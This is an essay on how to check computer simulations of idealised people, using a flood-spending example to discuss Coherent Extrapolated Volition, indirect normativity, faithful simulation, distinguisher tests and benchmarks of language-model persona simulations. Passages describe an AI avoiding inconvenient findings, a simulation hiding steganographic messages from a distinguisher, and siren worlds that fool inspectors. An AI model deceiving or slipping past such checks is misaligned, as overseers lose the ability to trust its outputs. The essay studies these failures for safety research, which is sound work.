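# Checking simulations of idealised people when there is nothing to compare them with

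## What an idealised human simulation is and what it would be used for

An idealised human simulation is a computer model of a real individual (the actual person) as they would be with better information, a calmer temper, more consistent views or far more time to think (the idealised person). Its purpose is to show what the idealised person would conclude. Most proposals to build such simulations come from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Moral philosophers have long imagined idealised people without using a computer. Doctors and relatives do something similar when they decide for an unconscious patient by asking what that patient would have chosen, which is known as substituted judgement.

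Suppose Maria lives in a city on a flood plain, and the city council asks her how much it should spend now to protect the people who will live there in 200 years from floods. Her current opinion is based on a few newspaper articles and one bad winter. The council would rather have the opinion she would hold after a year of study and calm debate with people who disagree with her. Maria has a job and two children and can't spare the year, so the council commissions a simulation of her as she would be at the end of it. The simulation returns a figure, say 40 million a year.

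Part of the council's question is factual: how high the river will be in 200 years, how long a concrete barrier lasts, and whether there will still be a city behind it. A year of study would help Maria with these, but a hydrologist could also answer them without knowing anything about her. The rest of the question is about value: how much a flooded home in 200 years should count against a leaking school roof now. Hydrology can't settle that, and the answer makes a large difference. Suppose the floods would do damage worth 1 billion in today's money. If Maria thinks harm counts the same whenever it happens, preventing the damage is worth up to 1 billion now. If she discounts harm by 1 per cent for each year of delay, the figure drops to about 137 million, because 1.01 multiplied by itself 200 times is about 7.3. At 3 per cent it is under 3 million. A simulation that had every fact about the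 river right could therefore be wrong by a factor of seven if its discount rate differed from Maria's by one percentage point.

### The three parts of a simulation

A simulation of this kind has to correctly model the actual person, the idealising change, and the long period of thinking that follows.

The model of actual Maria covers what she remembers and believes, what she cares about, and how she reacts when someone argues with her. If she distrusts the city's engineers because they misled people on her street ten years ago, the model should include that distrust and preferably the reason for it. At this stage, anyone who doubts the model can ask it and Maria the same question and compare their answers.

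The idealising change turns a model of Maria as she is into a model of Maria after a year of study and calm debate. This is hard to specify, because someone has to decide which books she reads, who argues with her, and what calm should take away. For example, Maria is angry about the last flood. If her anger is only a passing mood, calm should remove it. But she may be angry because the poorest streets flooded first and the council knew they would. In that case, removing the anger may also remove something she understands better than the council does.

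As the simulated Maria thinks through the year, each day's conclusions affect the next day's, so a small error near the start can grow. If she reads the economists in March, for example, she may find the philosophers unpersuasive in June. The real Maria, given the same year twice with trivial differences, might also finish with two different opinions. In that case, a good simulation would return a range of opinions.

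The council sees only the final figure. If 40 million is wrong, the council cannot tell from the figure whether the program modelled Maria inaccurately, changed her in the wrong way or let her reasoning drift off course. Two errors may also cancel each other out.

### The main proposals

The oldest of the main proposals is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an influential essay on what a superintelligent AI should aim at. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI would start from readouts of people's brains or approximate models of their minds. It would work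 out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had characters closer to the ones they wish they had, and had grown up together for longer, and it would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky said plainly that the name guarantees nothing, since someone could also give it to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

He also offered three rough measures of how far an extrapolation can go astray. Spread is unpredictability, as when Maria's simulated year ends at 5 million on some runs and 400 million on others. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Maria would resent the spending if the city went ahead and resent the neglect if it did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her present self. It is short if she would agree as soon as someone showed her the flood map, medium if she would need the year of education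 before the answer looked obvious, and long if the answer would baffle her. Yudkowsky wanted a much higher standard for a distant self's "do this" than for its "don't". When spread and muddle grow too large, his AI leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down in a controlled way. He also considered a human safeguard, a "Last Judge" who could veto the outcome. These measures help with a simulation that gives unstable or contradictory results, but they do much less about one with a steady bias. A program that made every simulated Maria slightly more like an economist would show little spread and little muddle, so the AI would not stop or call a programmer.

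*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the alignment research reference site Arbital, sorts the improvements into more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge along with some added self-control. It illustrates the last with a man who believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of sheer goodness, but who would change his mind if he saw a printout of his own emotions, including his bitterness towards people who wear such shoes. The article describes the proposal as far too hard for anyone's first advanced AI, partly because even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. This is the same problem as with Maria's anger, but it now applies to all of humanity.

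Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) tries to give a precise definition of an approach that Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. According to EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, this approach specifies an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, instead of listing them. Christiano's version needs only one human, who sits in what is effectively a sealed room, where everything that goes in and everything the person does in response can be recorded. The definition then picks out the simplest model consistent with the record and places it in an imaginary environment with enormous computing power and as much time as it needs. The AI's goal is whatever the model eventually settles on. The AI doesn't have to run this process in full. It only has to reason about how the process would probably turn out,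 much as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes below an enormous limit without counting them.

Because the definition is precise, a critic can point to a particular step and say what is wrong with it, which is hard to do with a phrase like "more the people we wished we were". A precise definition can still be wrong, and Christiano did not think his post was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed that, to his knowledge, it gave the first exact specification of a goal that was "not terrible", meaning one that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction.

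*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post on Christiano's scheme, objects that the engineering decisions hide ethical ones. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, so perhaps the model should leave it out, but the capacity to go hungry is also part of what lets people feel for others who do. The modeller has to choose, and after centuries of simulated reflection the choice may decide the verdict. The modeller also has to choose how long to run the simulation, and the post points out that nobody has strong intuitions about this, although people have argued about right and wrong for thousands of years. The objection seems right, but it does not show that the verdict is sensitive to each of these choices, and the post itself allows that the simulated person's moral views might stabilise in the long run. The definition alone gives no way to find out how much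 the verdict depends on these choices.

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, started from the weaknesses of real people in 2018. He argued that humans have safety problems much like those of AI systems, because they behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations and powerful agents can manipulate them. An emulated person living with other emulated people in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment would face neither danger. Dai proposed giving an AI a final goal that refers to whatever such a group would settle on after reflection. Computing this directly looked impractical, so the AI would also receive a hint that it could serve the goal for the time being by learning from actual humans. If those humans later became corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to drop the hint and work from the goal itself.

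This reverses the usual order of trust, and not everyone will accept that. A person who has lived through a flood may be a better judge of floods than an emulation in a pleasant virtual village. Defenders can answer that the emulated people may choose to undergo any experience they think would improve their judgement, when they feel ready for it, though they may be reluctant to choose painful ones. People also disagree more deeply about reflection itself. Some think gut feeling keeps people safe, because long chains of reasoning are how they talk themselves into atrocities. Others think gut feeling comes from a narrow range of ordinary cases and is no guide outside them. Instinct would be little help, for example, to someone who finds that sentient creatures have evolved inside a computer game and has to decide whether it is all right to switch the game off. Centuries of safe reflection might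 also lead to value drift, in which people's values change in ways their earlier selves would not accept as an improvement.

### Emulations, language models and predictions

People use "simulation" for at least three kinds of machine, and a council that orders one should know which kind it is getting.

A brain emulation copies the brain's mechanism. Engineers would scan Maria's brain in enough detail to reproduce how its parts affect one another, then run the copy. Nobody has done this for a human being. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists as an open problem how to tell an AI to scan a brain and simulate it accurately enough that the result is not crazy or psychotic. This is a low standard, because an emulation could be sane and hold a pleasant conversation without being Maria.

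A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns from text. A developer can give it a description of Maria, or train it further on her letters and emails, and ask it to answer as she would. This is cheap and already possible. But a model told to answer as Maria would after a year of study may produce the sort of thing people write after a year of study without having done any. The developer can reduce this risk by having the model read the flood reports and argue with opponents over many sessions, so that at least some process corresponds to the year, though that process may not resemble Maria's own thinking.

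A prediction need not contain anything like a person. A statistical program might use Maria's age, street and past votes to estimate an 80 per cent probability that she would favour the barrier. Predictions can be far more ambitious. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* discusses how someone with a very powerful prediction algorithm could use it to approximate the right answer to any question, though it acknowledges that what counts as "right" is far from clear. In Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*, an AI always takes the action that its user would most probably think best after considering the situation at great length. The design formally defines the "user" as a mapping from inputs to outputs, using concrete examples and a rule for learning from them. The rule doesn't provide an efficient way to find the model it defines.

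Christiano's scheme doesn't fit neatly into any one of these categories, because its goal refers to a simulated person, while the AI pursuing that goal only predicts what the person would conclude. A prediction alone leaves only the answer to check. With an emulation, someone could also compare its internal states with a brain, and with a language model, they could read its written trail, which may or may not reflect how it reached its answer.

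### Reference standards, verification and validation

The standard way to check a new medical test is to compare its results with those of a method doctors already trust. Suppose a company invents a blood test for a cancer. Doctors give 1,000 patients both the blood test and a biopsy, in which they take a piece of tissue and examine it under a microscope. The biopsies find cancer in 100 patients. The blood test flags 90 of those and 45 of the 900 healthy patients, so it catches 90 per cent of the cancers and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the healthy patients. The biopsy is the reference standard, an independent and trusted way of finding the right answer, against which doctors can score the new test. It does not have to be perfect (a needle can miss a tumour), but doctors need better grounds for trusting it than for trusting the blood test, and those grounds must not come from the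 blood test itself.

Validation is the comparison just described, which checks that results match what they are meant to represent. Verification checks only that the specified procedure was followed. The laboratory verifies the blood test when it confirms that the technicians kept the samples at the right temperature, used the right amount of reagent and did the arithmetic correctly. A test can pass verification and still be worthless if the protein it measures has nothing to do with cancer.

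Engineers can verify that the program simulating Maria loaded the flood studies on the agreed list, ran the debates and completed the simulated year. Validation would mean comparing the 40 million with the figure the real Maria would reach after that year, which nobody has. The factual part of the question can be checked against what has happened in 200 years, but there is no such check for the value part. The council could perhaps wait a year for the real Maria to do the studying, but it could not wait for a thousand years of reflection.

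Checking whether the verdict seems sensible is a weak substitute for comparison. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Yudkowsky's essay, has described the problem in a simpler case, an AI that designs a transit system. People have to judge the design for themselves, because they have no independent measure of how well it satisfies their actual preferences. If it is easier to come up with a bad design that looks good than with a good one, then a design's looking good is poor evidence that it is good. The evidence is even poorer when the system contains a model of the humans it has to please, as an idealised human simulation necessarily does. Trying again until the answer looks right does not help much either. According to Arbital, if a project needed a dozen attempts to define extrapolated volition, the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first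 whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

The council has a figure of 40 million from a program that may well have done what its makers specified, but it has nothing to compare the figure with. Can the council reasonably use a verdict like this when no independent standard shows that the simulation was produced correctly, and if so, how much weight should it give the verdict?

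## What it would mean to produce the simulation correctly

Before the council can check whether the program simulated Maria correctly, it has to decide what counts as correct. The standard might be that the simulation ends with exactly the figure she would have reached, that it preserves everything about her that matters, that it serves the council as well as she would have, or that nobody can tell its results from hers. A simulation can meet some of these standards and fail others.

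### Exact reproduction

An exact simulation would reproduce every thought the real Maria would have had during her year of study and finish with the same figure. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, a short article for Arbital, rules this out because the brain is "almost certainly a chaotic system". In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they are as large as the system's ordinary variation. If an error in the simulation doubled every hour, an error of one part in a billion would reach full size in about 30 hours, because 2 multiplied by itself 30 times is slightly more than a billion. A scan of her brain a thousand times more precise would delay this by only about ten hours.

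The article gives no measurements to show that brains are chaotic, but exact reproduction would be the wrong standard even if they were not. The real Maria might reach different opinions in two nearly identical years, so the program may need to reproduce a range rather than a single figure. Similarly, weather forecasters can say how many wet days March usually has, but not whether it will rain on a particular day next March.

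### Adequate and faithful simulation

Yudkowsky starts with a physical process, D, that would produce trustworthy and very valuable information if someone ran it for long enough in a specified environment. For the council, D is the real Maria spending a year with the flood studies and her opponents. The task is to compute a simulation of D, written S, faster than D itself could run. S is adequate if using it in place of D, for whatever purpose people had in mind, gives almost the same expected value:

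|expected value of using S − expected value of using D| ≤ ε

Here ε (epsilon) is whatever small loss the users are prepared to accept.

This is close to what the council wants, but nobody can apply it without already knowing how to value the results. Suppose the real Maria would finish at 10 million half the time and 70 million half the time, while the program always returns her average, 40 million. If every million spent buys the same amount of protection, the council loses nothing, on average, by using the program. But suppose a barrier only works if it costs at least 60 million. The council would then build a working barrier half the time if it followed the real Maria, but never if it followed the program.

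An engineer can tell the council what a working barrier costs, but the council also has to know how much a working barrier in 200 years is worth compared with a dry school today. It wanted Maria to answer that question, so it would need to know at least part of her answer before it could certify that the simulation is adequate.

Yudkowsky hopes to get round this with faithful simulation, which rules out distortions in general instead of only the harmful ones. He compares it to asking an AI to have a low impact on the world, which may be simpler to define than a low *bad* impact. In his example of a distortion, an AI makes a slight but consistent error in modelling serotonin, a chemical that nerve cells use for signalling, and the error turns the simulated person into a psychopath. A faithful simulation would exclude that error and probably many changes that nobody would mind, though it can't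 be so strict that the computer has to track individual quarks or runs too slowly to be useful. A faithful simulation of Maria might have to include her hay fever. This is wasteful, but it means the council doesn't have to decide whether hay fever affects her opinions about floods.

The values don't disappear entirely, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Someone still has to say which features of the brain a simulation has to preserve. The number of times Maria's synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) fire in a day is either odd or even, and a simulation could in principle preserve that, but nobody would care whether it did. Even describing the function of a group of neurons involves treating them as a means to some end that people have chosen.

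Yudkowsky would like the AI to test faithfulness only on small pieces of brain, such as single neurons and the synapses between them, and on nothing larger than two interacting cortical columns (small clusters of cells in the brain's outer layer). If the pieces behave correctly, the whole brain should too. The AI wouldn't need to understand high-level matters such as Maria's sense of fairness. Testing small pieces also reduces the risk of what Yudkowsky calls "mindcrime", because an AI that ran millions of whole simulated brains for ten seconds each might be creating millions of people and then killing them.

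A simulation can also be faithful only to a definite process, so someone has to decide first how to idealise the person. A program could simulate a calmer Maria faithfully even if the council had chosen the wrong kind of calm.

### Small errors that all point one way

Yudkowsky himself points out a weakness in tests on small pieces. A change to one simulated neuron may be smaller than the random disturbance heat causes in a real one, and so look harmless. But if every neuron changes by that much, and all the changes push the person in the same direction, the result may be a different person.

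Suppose that Maria's concern for future people depends on the sum of a million small components in her brain, and the program gets each one wrong by about 0.001. On this scale, a total shift of 1 is too small to notice, and a shift of 100 would change her politics. If the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, most of them cancel out, and the typical total is 0.001 multiplied by the square root of a million, which is 1. If they are all positive, the total is 0.001 multiplied by a million, which is 1,000. An engineer who checks only whether each component is within 0.001 of its proper value would pass both simulations.

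The engineer can do better by recording the direction of each error as well as its size. Suppose the components have random errors of 0.001 and a shared upward bias of 0.0001. Over a million components, the bias adds up to a shift of 100. Averaging the errors of 400 components reduces the random part to 0.001 divided by the square root of 400, or 0.00005. The bias is then twice as large as the remaining noise and starts to show. A bias large enough to change Maria's politics would therefore show up in a fairly small sample.

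However, the engineer has to know which direction of error in each component makes Maria more concerned for future people. Perhaps half of the components do this when they are too high, and the other half when they are too low. A bias that raises the first half and lowers the second averages zero across the sample, but it still shifts her concern by 100. To find it, the engineer would have to know how each component affects that concern, which is knowledge the tests on small pieces were supposed to make unnecessary.

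These figures illustrate the problem but don't predict its size, because a brain is not a simple sum. Feedback in a real brain may amplify a shared error or correct it, as a thermostat corrects for an open window.

### The distinguisher test

Christiano suggested a different standard in a comment under Yudkowsky's article: a good model should be hard to tell from the real system by its inputs and outputs alone. In the simplest test, someone tosses a coin to choose between a result from the real process and one from the simulation, shows the chosen result to a distinguisher (a person or program), and asks which it was. Guessing would be right half the time. A simulation of a chaotic process can still meet this standard, because it has to match only the pattern of results, not any particular run.

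Suppose the real Maria's figure would be low in 30 per cent of years, middling in 50 per cent and high in 20 per cent, while the program gives low figures in 20 per cent of runs, middling ones in 50 per cent and high ones in 30 per cent. The best strategy for telling the two apart is to say "real" for a low figure and "simulated" for a high one, and to toss a coin for a middling one, which is right 55 per cent of the time.

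The general rule uses the total variation distance, d, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two processes give to any set of results. Here it is 0.1, the gap for low figures. If a distinguisher says "real" for every result in some set A, the chance that it is right is

½ × P(A) + ½ × (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ × (P(A) − Q(A))

where P(A) is the probability that the real process gives a result in A and Q(A) is the same probability for the simulation. The best distinguisher picks the set with the largest gap, so it is right with probability 1/2 + d/2. When d is 0 it can only guess, and when d is 1 it is always right.

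The same d limits how much the council can lose by using the simulation. If we pair 100 real years with 100 simulated ones so that as many pairs as possible match, both figures are low in 20 pairs, middling in 50 and high in 20. In the other 10, the real figure is low and the simulated one is high. If the council acts only on whether the figure is low, middling or high, the simulation can change its decision only in those 10 pairs. In each, the council can lose at most the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. If that difference is 500 million, using the simulation for one decision changes the expected value by at most 0.1 × 500 million, or 50 million.

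This gives the council a way to show that a simulation is adequate without first agreeing on how to value the results, because it only needs to know d and the range of the stakes. When the stakes are high, d has to be tiny. With a range of 1 billion and an acceptable loss of 1 million, d can be no more than 0.001, so even the best distinguisher would be right only 50.05 per cent of the time. Telling that apart from guessing with reasonable confidence would take about four million trials, and roughly half of them would need a real Maria to study for a year. For an idealised person, there are no real results to compare with.

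The bound also covers only one decision. If the council consulted the program 50 times, the distances could add up to 50 times d. Distances can also add up within the simulated year. If each simulated day differs from a real one by a distance of 0.001, given the same days before it, the distance for the whole year could be as large as 0.365.

In practice, nobody has the best possible distinguisher. Any other one relies on a set of results where the gap is at most d. If it is right 51 per cent of the time over a great many trials, d is at least 0.02 but could be far larger. In the earlier example, the program always returns 40 million, when the real Maria would finish at either 10 million or 70 million. A distinguisher that compares only averages finds no difference, but d is 1 because one that looks at individual figures is right every time.

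Cryptographers deliberately consider only distinguishers with limited running time. The lecture notes *Defining security of cryptographic primitives* call two sources of data indistinguishable if no program with a reasonable running time can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. For example, a program that stretches 100 random bits into 1,000 can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible strings of that length, so the distance d between its output and 1,000 truly random bits is almost 1. Cryptographers still believe that no real attacker could tell the two apart, although an attacker with unlimited time could.

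A similar argument would protect the council only if the distinguisher had access to the results of acting on the program's figures. If those results were noticeably worse than the results of acting on Maria's, even a limited distinguisher could use the difference to detect the simulation. But a flood that happens in 200 years can't be part of any test today, so the council could do badly by relying on a simulation that had passed every available test.

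### The dispute over equally competent distinguishers

Christiano's answer to the problem of weak distinguishers was to pit the program that builds the simulation against one that is equally competent at exposing it. Researchers were already training image generators this way in 2016. One neural network produces pictures, a second learns to tell them from photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. The approach depends on the distinguisher being able to learn to detect the important differences. Christiano thought this was probably easy if the distinguisher is powerful and the difference matters, and he expected Yudkowsky to think it far too hard to count on. He also considered giving the distinguisher intermediate results or simulated measurements of the brain, but doubted that this would help much.

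Yudkowsky replied on 17 April 2016 and was more hopeful than Christiano had expected. He called the approach promising and thought it very possible that a simulation of a human is faithful if a reasonably smart system can't detect any expected differences in how columns of neurons behave. He then listed ways the approach might fail.

An AI told to make sure there are "no differences you know about" might, in effect, avoid finding out about the inconvenient ones. A more limited AI, which couldn't compare thousands of simulated people with thousands of brains in vats, would have to rely on tests of columns. These tests might miss small differences between neurons that together gave the simulated person an 80 per cent chance of schizophrenia. This is again the problem of errors that all go in the same direction. The tests most likely to catch the schizophrenia are runs of whole simulated people,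 which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid for ethical reasons.

He also worried that an equally smart distinguisher might always win, especially against a simulation fast enough to be useful. If every useful simulation fails, the test can't separate the good ones from the bad. He thought this could probably be fixed, though perhaps not easily.

In the copy of Arbital's *Faithful simulation* that includes the thread, the last reply is unsigned, but the context suggests it is Christiano's. It accepts that a test every simulation fails is a big problem, and adds that this is partly why image generators trained against a distinguisher are hard to train. But the problem doesn't affect every process. If the output is a single yes or no, a distinguisher has very little information to use.

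Suppose the simulated Maria writes a 200-page report and always types two spaces after a full stop, which the real Maria never does. A distinguisher that reads the report is right every time, so d is 1 and the bound allows for the loss of everything at stake, even though the spaces do no harm. Now suppose the council asks only whether to build the barrier. If the real Maria would say yes in 70 per cent of years and the simulated one does so in 68 per cent of runs, d is 0.02. The council acts only on the answer, so this is the d it needs for the bound. But comparing only the answers leaves the report untested, and a distinguisher that read it might have detected that the simulated Maria stopped disagreeing with anyone in April.

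The unsigned reply also raises the opposite worry, that even an equally smart distinguisher can't reliably tell a bad simulation from a good one. Its example is steganography, which hides information inside ordinary-looking text or pictures. The simulated report might encode a message in its choice between "flood" and "inundation", and it would look like normal prose to a distinguisher without the key needed to decode it. The real Maria would not have put the message there, and another program with the key could act on it.

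The same test can therefore reject a harmless simulation because of its spacing and pass a harmful one that carries a hidden message. If a simulation fails, the council should find out how the distinguisher identified it before discarding it. A pass means little unless the council knows which faults the distinguisher could have detected. One way to find out is to plant faults and see how many the distinguisher detects.

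### How researchers test models of brains

Researchers who model brains today work with animals or parts of brains, and mostly check their models by predicting recorded activity that was not used in training. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, published in 2025 by Eric Wang and colleagues, describes a model trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films and tested on other kinds of images, such as moving dots and noise patterns. Wang and colleagues scored the model by correlating predicted with recorded activity, and adjusted the score because a neuron responds a little differently each time the mouse sees the same thing. In practice, this adjustment drops the demand for exact reproduction. In the same year, Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues presented ZAPBench, which tests models on a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons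 in a young zebrafish. Models have to forecast roughly the next half-minute of activity and are scored by the average size of their errors.

These tests compare models with real brains, and the council has no such comparison. But they are better at catching scattered errors than shared ones. A correlation doesn't change if a model makes every neuron 5 per cent too active, and an average of error sizes ignores the direction of each error. Researchers could add a test for shared bias, but they would still need to know which directions matter. Simulating half a minute of a fish's neural activity is also very different from simulating a year of a person's reasoning about floods.

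A developer could train a model to imitate what a person says and does, without simulating their brain. In the discussion under *alignment as uploading with more steps*, a post about models of people as a route to aligned AI, one participant finds this more practical than trying to point an AI at the actual person. Another is sceptical, because machine learning systems are notorious for failing on cases unlike those in their training data. Idealised Maria would be such a case, because the council wants the opinion she would have after a year that none of her letters cover.

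### The view that the output is right by definition

All of these standards compare the simulation with something outside it. Some philosophers hold that idealised judgement itself needs no such comparison. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* examines a view called idealising subjectivism, on which something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, their idealised attitudes favour it. The "because" is essential, since someone who believes in objective value could also expect an idealised Maria to favour the right policy, as a fully informed person would notice that it was right. The idealising subjectivist thinks Maria's idealised attitudes make the policy valuable relative to her, so there is no independent fact about its value for her to notice.

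Even if this view is correct and idealised Maria cannot be wrong about what is valuable relative to her, the program can be wrong about idealised Maria. If she would have settled on 10 million and a fault in the program turned this into 40 million, the view gives the council no reason to spend 40 million. To rule out such errors, someone would have to define the right answer as whatever this particular program returns. The council would then need only verification, but the program's faults would become part of the definition, so if a slight error with serotonin made the simulated Maria callous, callousness would count as correct.

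Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, objected to treating even the intended procedure as a definition of human values, arguing that we can already name ways it could go wrong. Social pressure among the idealised people might turn ugly, or an apparently ideal environment might twist them in unforeseen ways. They might also fall for what Armstrong calls a siren world. His essay *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes this as a terrible possible future that meets all of people's criteria for a good one and draws in anyone who inspects it. An unrestricted search through all possible futures would eventually find one. He says Christiano's indirect normativity, which involves something like such a search, inspired the idea.

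People immediately understand the worry that the procedure might end in a siren world. This worry would make no sense if the procedure's output were good by definition, so people must have some idea of human values that is separate from the procedure.

Vladimir Nesov, another writer on alignment, replied that the idealised people can make the same criticisms from inside. They know such failures are possible, so they have a reason to develop a theory of them. They could then quarantine parts of their own process and examine them from outside. Any failure that someone can fix by noticing it in a running system should disappear once people can anticipate it.

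Armstrong replied that this argument could be used against almost any objection, since it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the problems himself, and he didn't trust idealised versions of other people to think of them, or to do so before altering themselves. He assumed that other people would think of problems he had missed. This suggested including many different idealised people, but a larger group has more ways of going wrong socially. He wanted many people to look for flaws before anyone built the system. Another participant suggested a middle position, in which people today might only have to identify a core of critical considerations and the idealised people could work out the rest from those.

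Nesov also asked why people today should be better able to solve these problems than their successors inside the procedure. One answer was that we understand the pressures on us now much better than the pressures on simulated people in the future, and that we agree more strongly with our present values than with whatever values they end up holding. On that basis, people should work on the questions about values early and leave the technical ones for later.

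Nesov's reply works best for failures that the idealised people can still notice. If Maria's simulated opponents started to bully her, she could complain, and her colleagues could examine the debates. If she slowly came to enjoy agreeing with her opponents, she might examine the same debates and conclude that everyone had become more reasonable, while the actual Maria might disagree after reading the transcript.

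## How well simulations match people who can be asked

The council can ask Maria for her views now, but it can't ask the version of her who has spent a year studying floods. People's own answers are an imperfect standard for checking simulations of them as they are. Researchers have built language-model simulations of real people and scored them against such answers. Any claim about how well a program simulates idealised people has to start from these results.

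### Two-hour interviews and a two-week retest

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 adults in the United States. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. A language model then received the whole transcript and an instruction to imitate that person. The participants and their simulations answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, completed a personality questionnaire and played a set of economic games. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the survey, the questionnaire and the games.

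The repeat was necessary because people are inconsistent. Participants gave the same survey answer both times in 81.25 per cent of cases, while the simulations matched their first answers in 68.85 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives what the paper calls normalised accuracy:

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, warns against reading this result as 85 per cent agreement. It adds that the study measured fidelity on questionnaires and tasks, not over long periods.

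If Maria were a typical participant, her simulation would match about 122 of her 177 answers and miss 55. She would change 33 of her own answers after two weeks. Even if the simulation missed all 33 of those, it would also miss about 22 questions that she answered the same way both times. The ratio would be the same whether those 22 concerned her television habits or her duties to future generations.

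With an average of 3.7 options per question, random guessing would be right 27 per cent of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.33. Simulations given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and those given the interview scored 0.14 higher.

The maximum score may also be higher than 1. Suppose Maria has a settled opinion on every question but ticks the wrong box one time in ten. Her two sets of answers would agree about 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), close to the real figure. A simulation that always gave her settled opinion would match 90 per cent of her first answers and score 1.11 (0.9 ÷ 0.81). If everyone answered like Maria, the simulations' score of 0.85 would be about 77 per cent of the maximum. But some people change their minds in two weeks, and others have no settled opinion, so the real maximum is unknown.

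Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than the GPT-4o they first used, and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. With the interview alone, raw agreement was 69.4 per cent, almost unchanged from before. Adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised it by about three percentage points. In a comparison covering 200 participants, a simulation given only demographic details agreed with the real person 61 per cent of the time and with a simulation given no information about anyone 75 per cent of the time, so its answers were mostly generic. With the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time.

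The economic games are closer to the council's question, because players decide how much money to give a stranger or pay into a common pot. The extra material didn't improve predictions in these games. No simulation that worked from a prompt predicted individual choices more closely than a program that predicted the average choice for everyone. On average, the simulated players also came closer than real people to the choice that earns the most money. A council that wants to know what Maria would give up for strangers in 200 years should give these poor results more weight than the encouraging survey results.

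### Simulating groups

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested whether 45 language models could predict how groups of people divide over a question. They combined 20 datasets, covering opinions, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other tasks. Their score uses the total variation distance, d, from the distinguisher test:

score = 100 × (1 − d(people, model) / d(people, even split))

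Suppose 80 per cent of residents favour the barrier and 20 per cent oppose it. Guessing an even split is off by 0.3. A model that predicts 62 to 38 is off by 0.18, and scores 100 × (1 − 0.18/0.3) = 40. The benchmark itself divides by the even-split guess's average error across the whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero when a question is evenly split. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, so its predictions were closer to an even split than to the real answers. Ten models scored below zero, meaning they did worse than guessing an even split.

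Within each family, larger models generally did better, with scores rising by a roughly equal amount each time the number of parameters doubled. Giving models more time to reason had little effect, raising one model's score from 27.77 to 28.99 and lowering Claude's from 40.80 to 39.46. Hu and colleagues suspect that explicit reasoning makes a model too rational to imitate people who answer quickly by rule of thumb. The benchmark includes nobody who really had thought for a year, so the council can't learn from it whether more reasoning would help a model imitate such a person.

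Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and on the most divisive questions tuning made models worse. Hu and colleagues suggest that a raw model learns to give some probability to everything people might write, while tuning rewards it for settling on one good answer. A tuned model may settle too soon on questions such as how much to spend on people who will live 200 years from now.

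These scores come from old models, and newer ones may do better, since SimBench scores correlated closely with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning. But the accuracy of Park's simulations based on interviews alone barely changed between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that the more capable models it tested had the same faults as a small one.

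One study gave four models people's demographic details and asked for answers to questions from the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in the study's data. It compared the models with a simple table that looks up the most common answer among real people with the same details. On the American questions, the models at best matched the table's accuracy. On the international ones, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

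The models also stereotyped people, making differences between groups two to four times too large. Political leaning explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the simulated answers. Chen and colleagues limit these conclusions to simulations built from demographic details, and Park's results suggest that adding interviews and survey answers helps. A council that gave a model only Maria's age, street and party would risk getting an exaggerated version of the party's opinion.

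### Too consistent to be human

A simulation can get the average answer right and still misrepresent how people answer. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, therefore ran eleven tests on nine models, using twenty sources of human data. Four tests measure how repetition, rewording and changes in the survey affect answers. Three check whether questionnaires still measure the traits they are supposed to, and the other four compare simulated populations, individuals and experimental results with human data. Like several of Park's co-authors, the researchers work for a company in this field, but they report unflattering results.

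When a personality questionnaire repeated an item word for word, people gave the same answer about 73 per cent of the time. Seven of the nine models were more consistent, and one reached 99 per cent. When researchers reworded questions without changing their meaning, people agreed with themselves about 85 per cent of the time, while eight models never changed an answer. In another task, people said how strongly they would believe something if 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 per cent of scientists agreed on it. About 48 per cent of people lowered their belief at least once as scientific agreement rose, but none of the models did.

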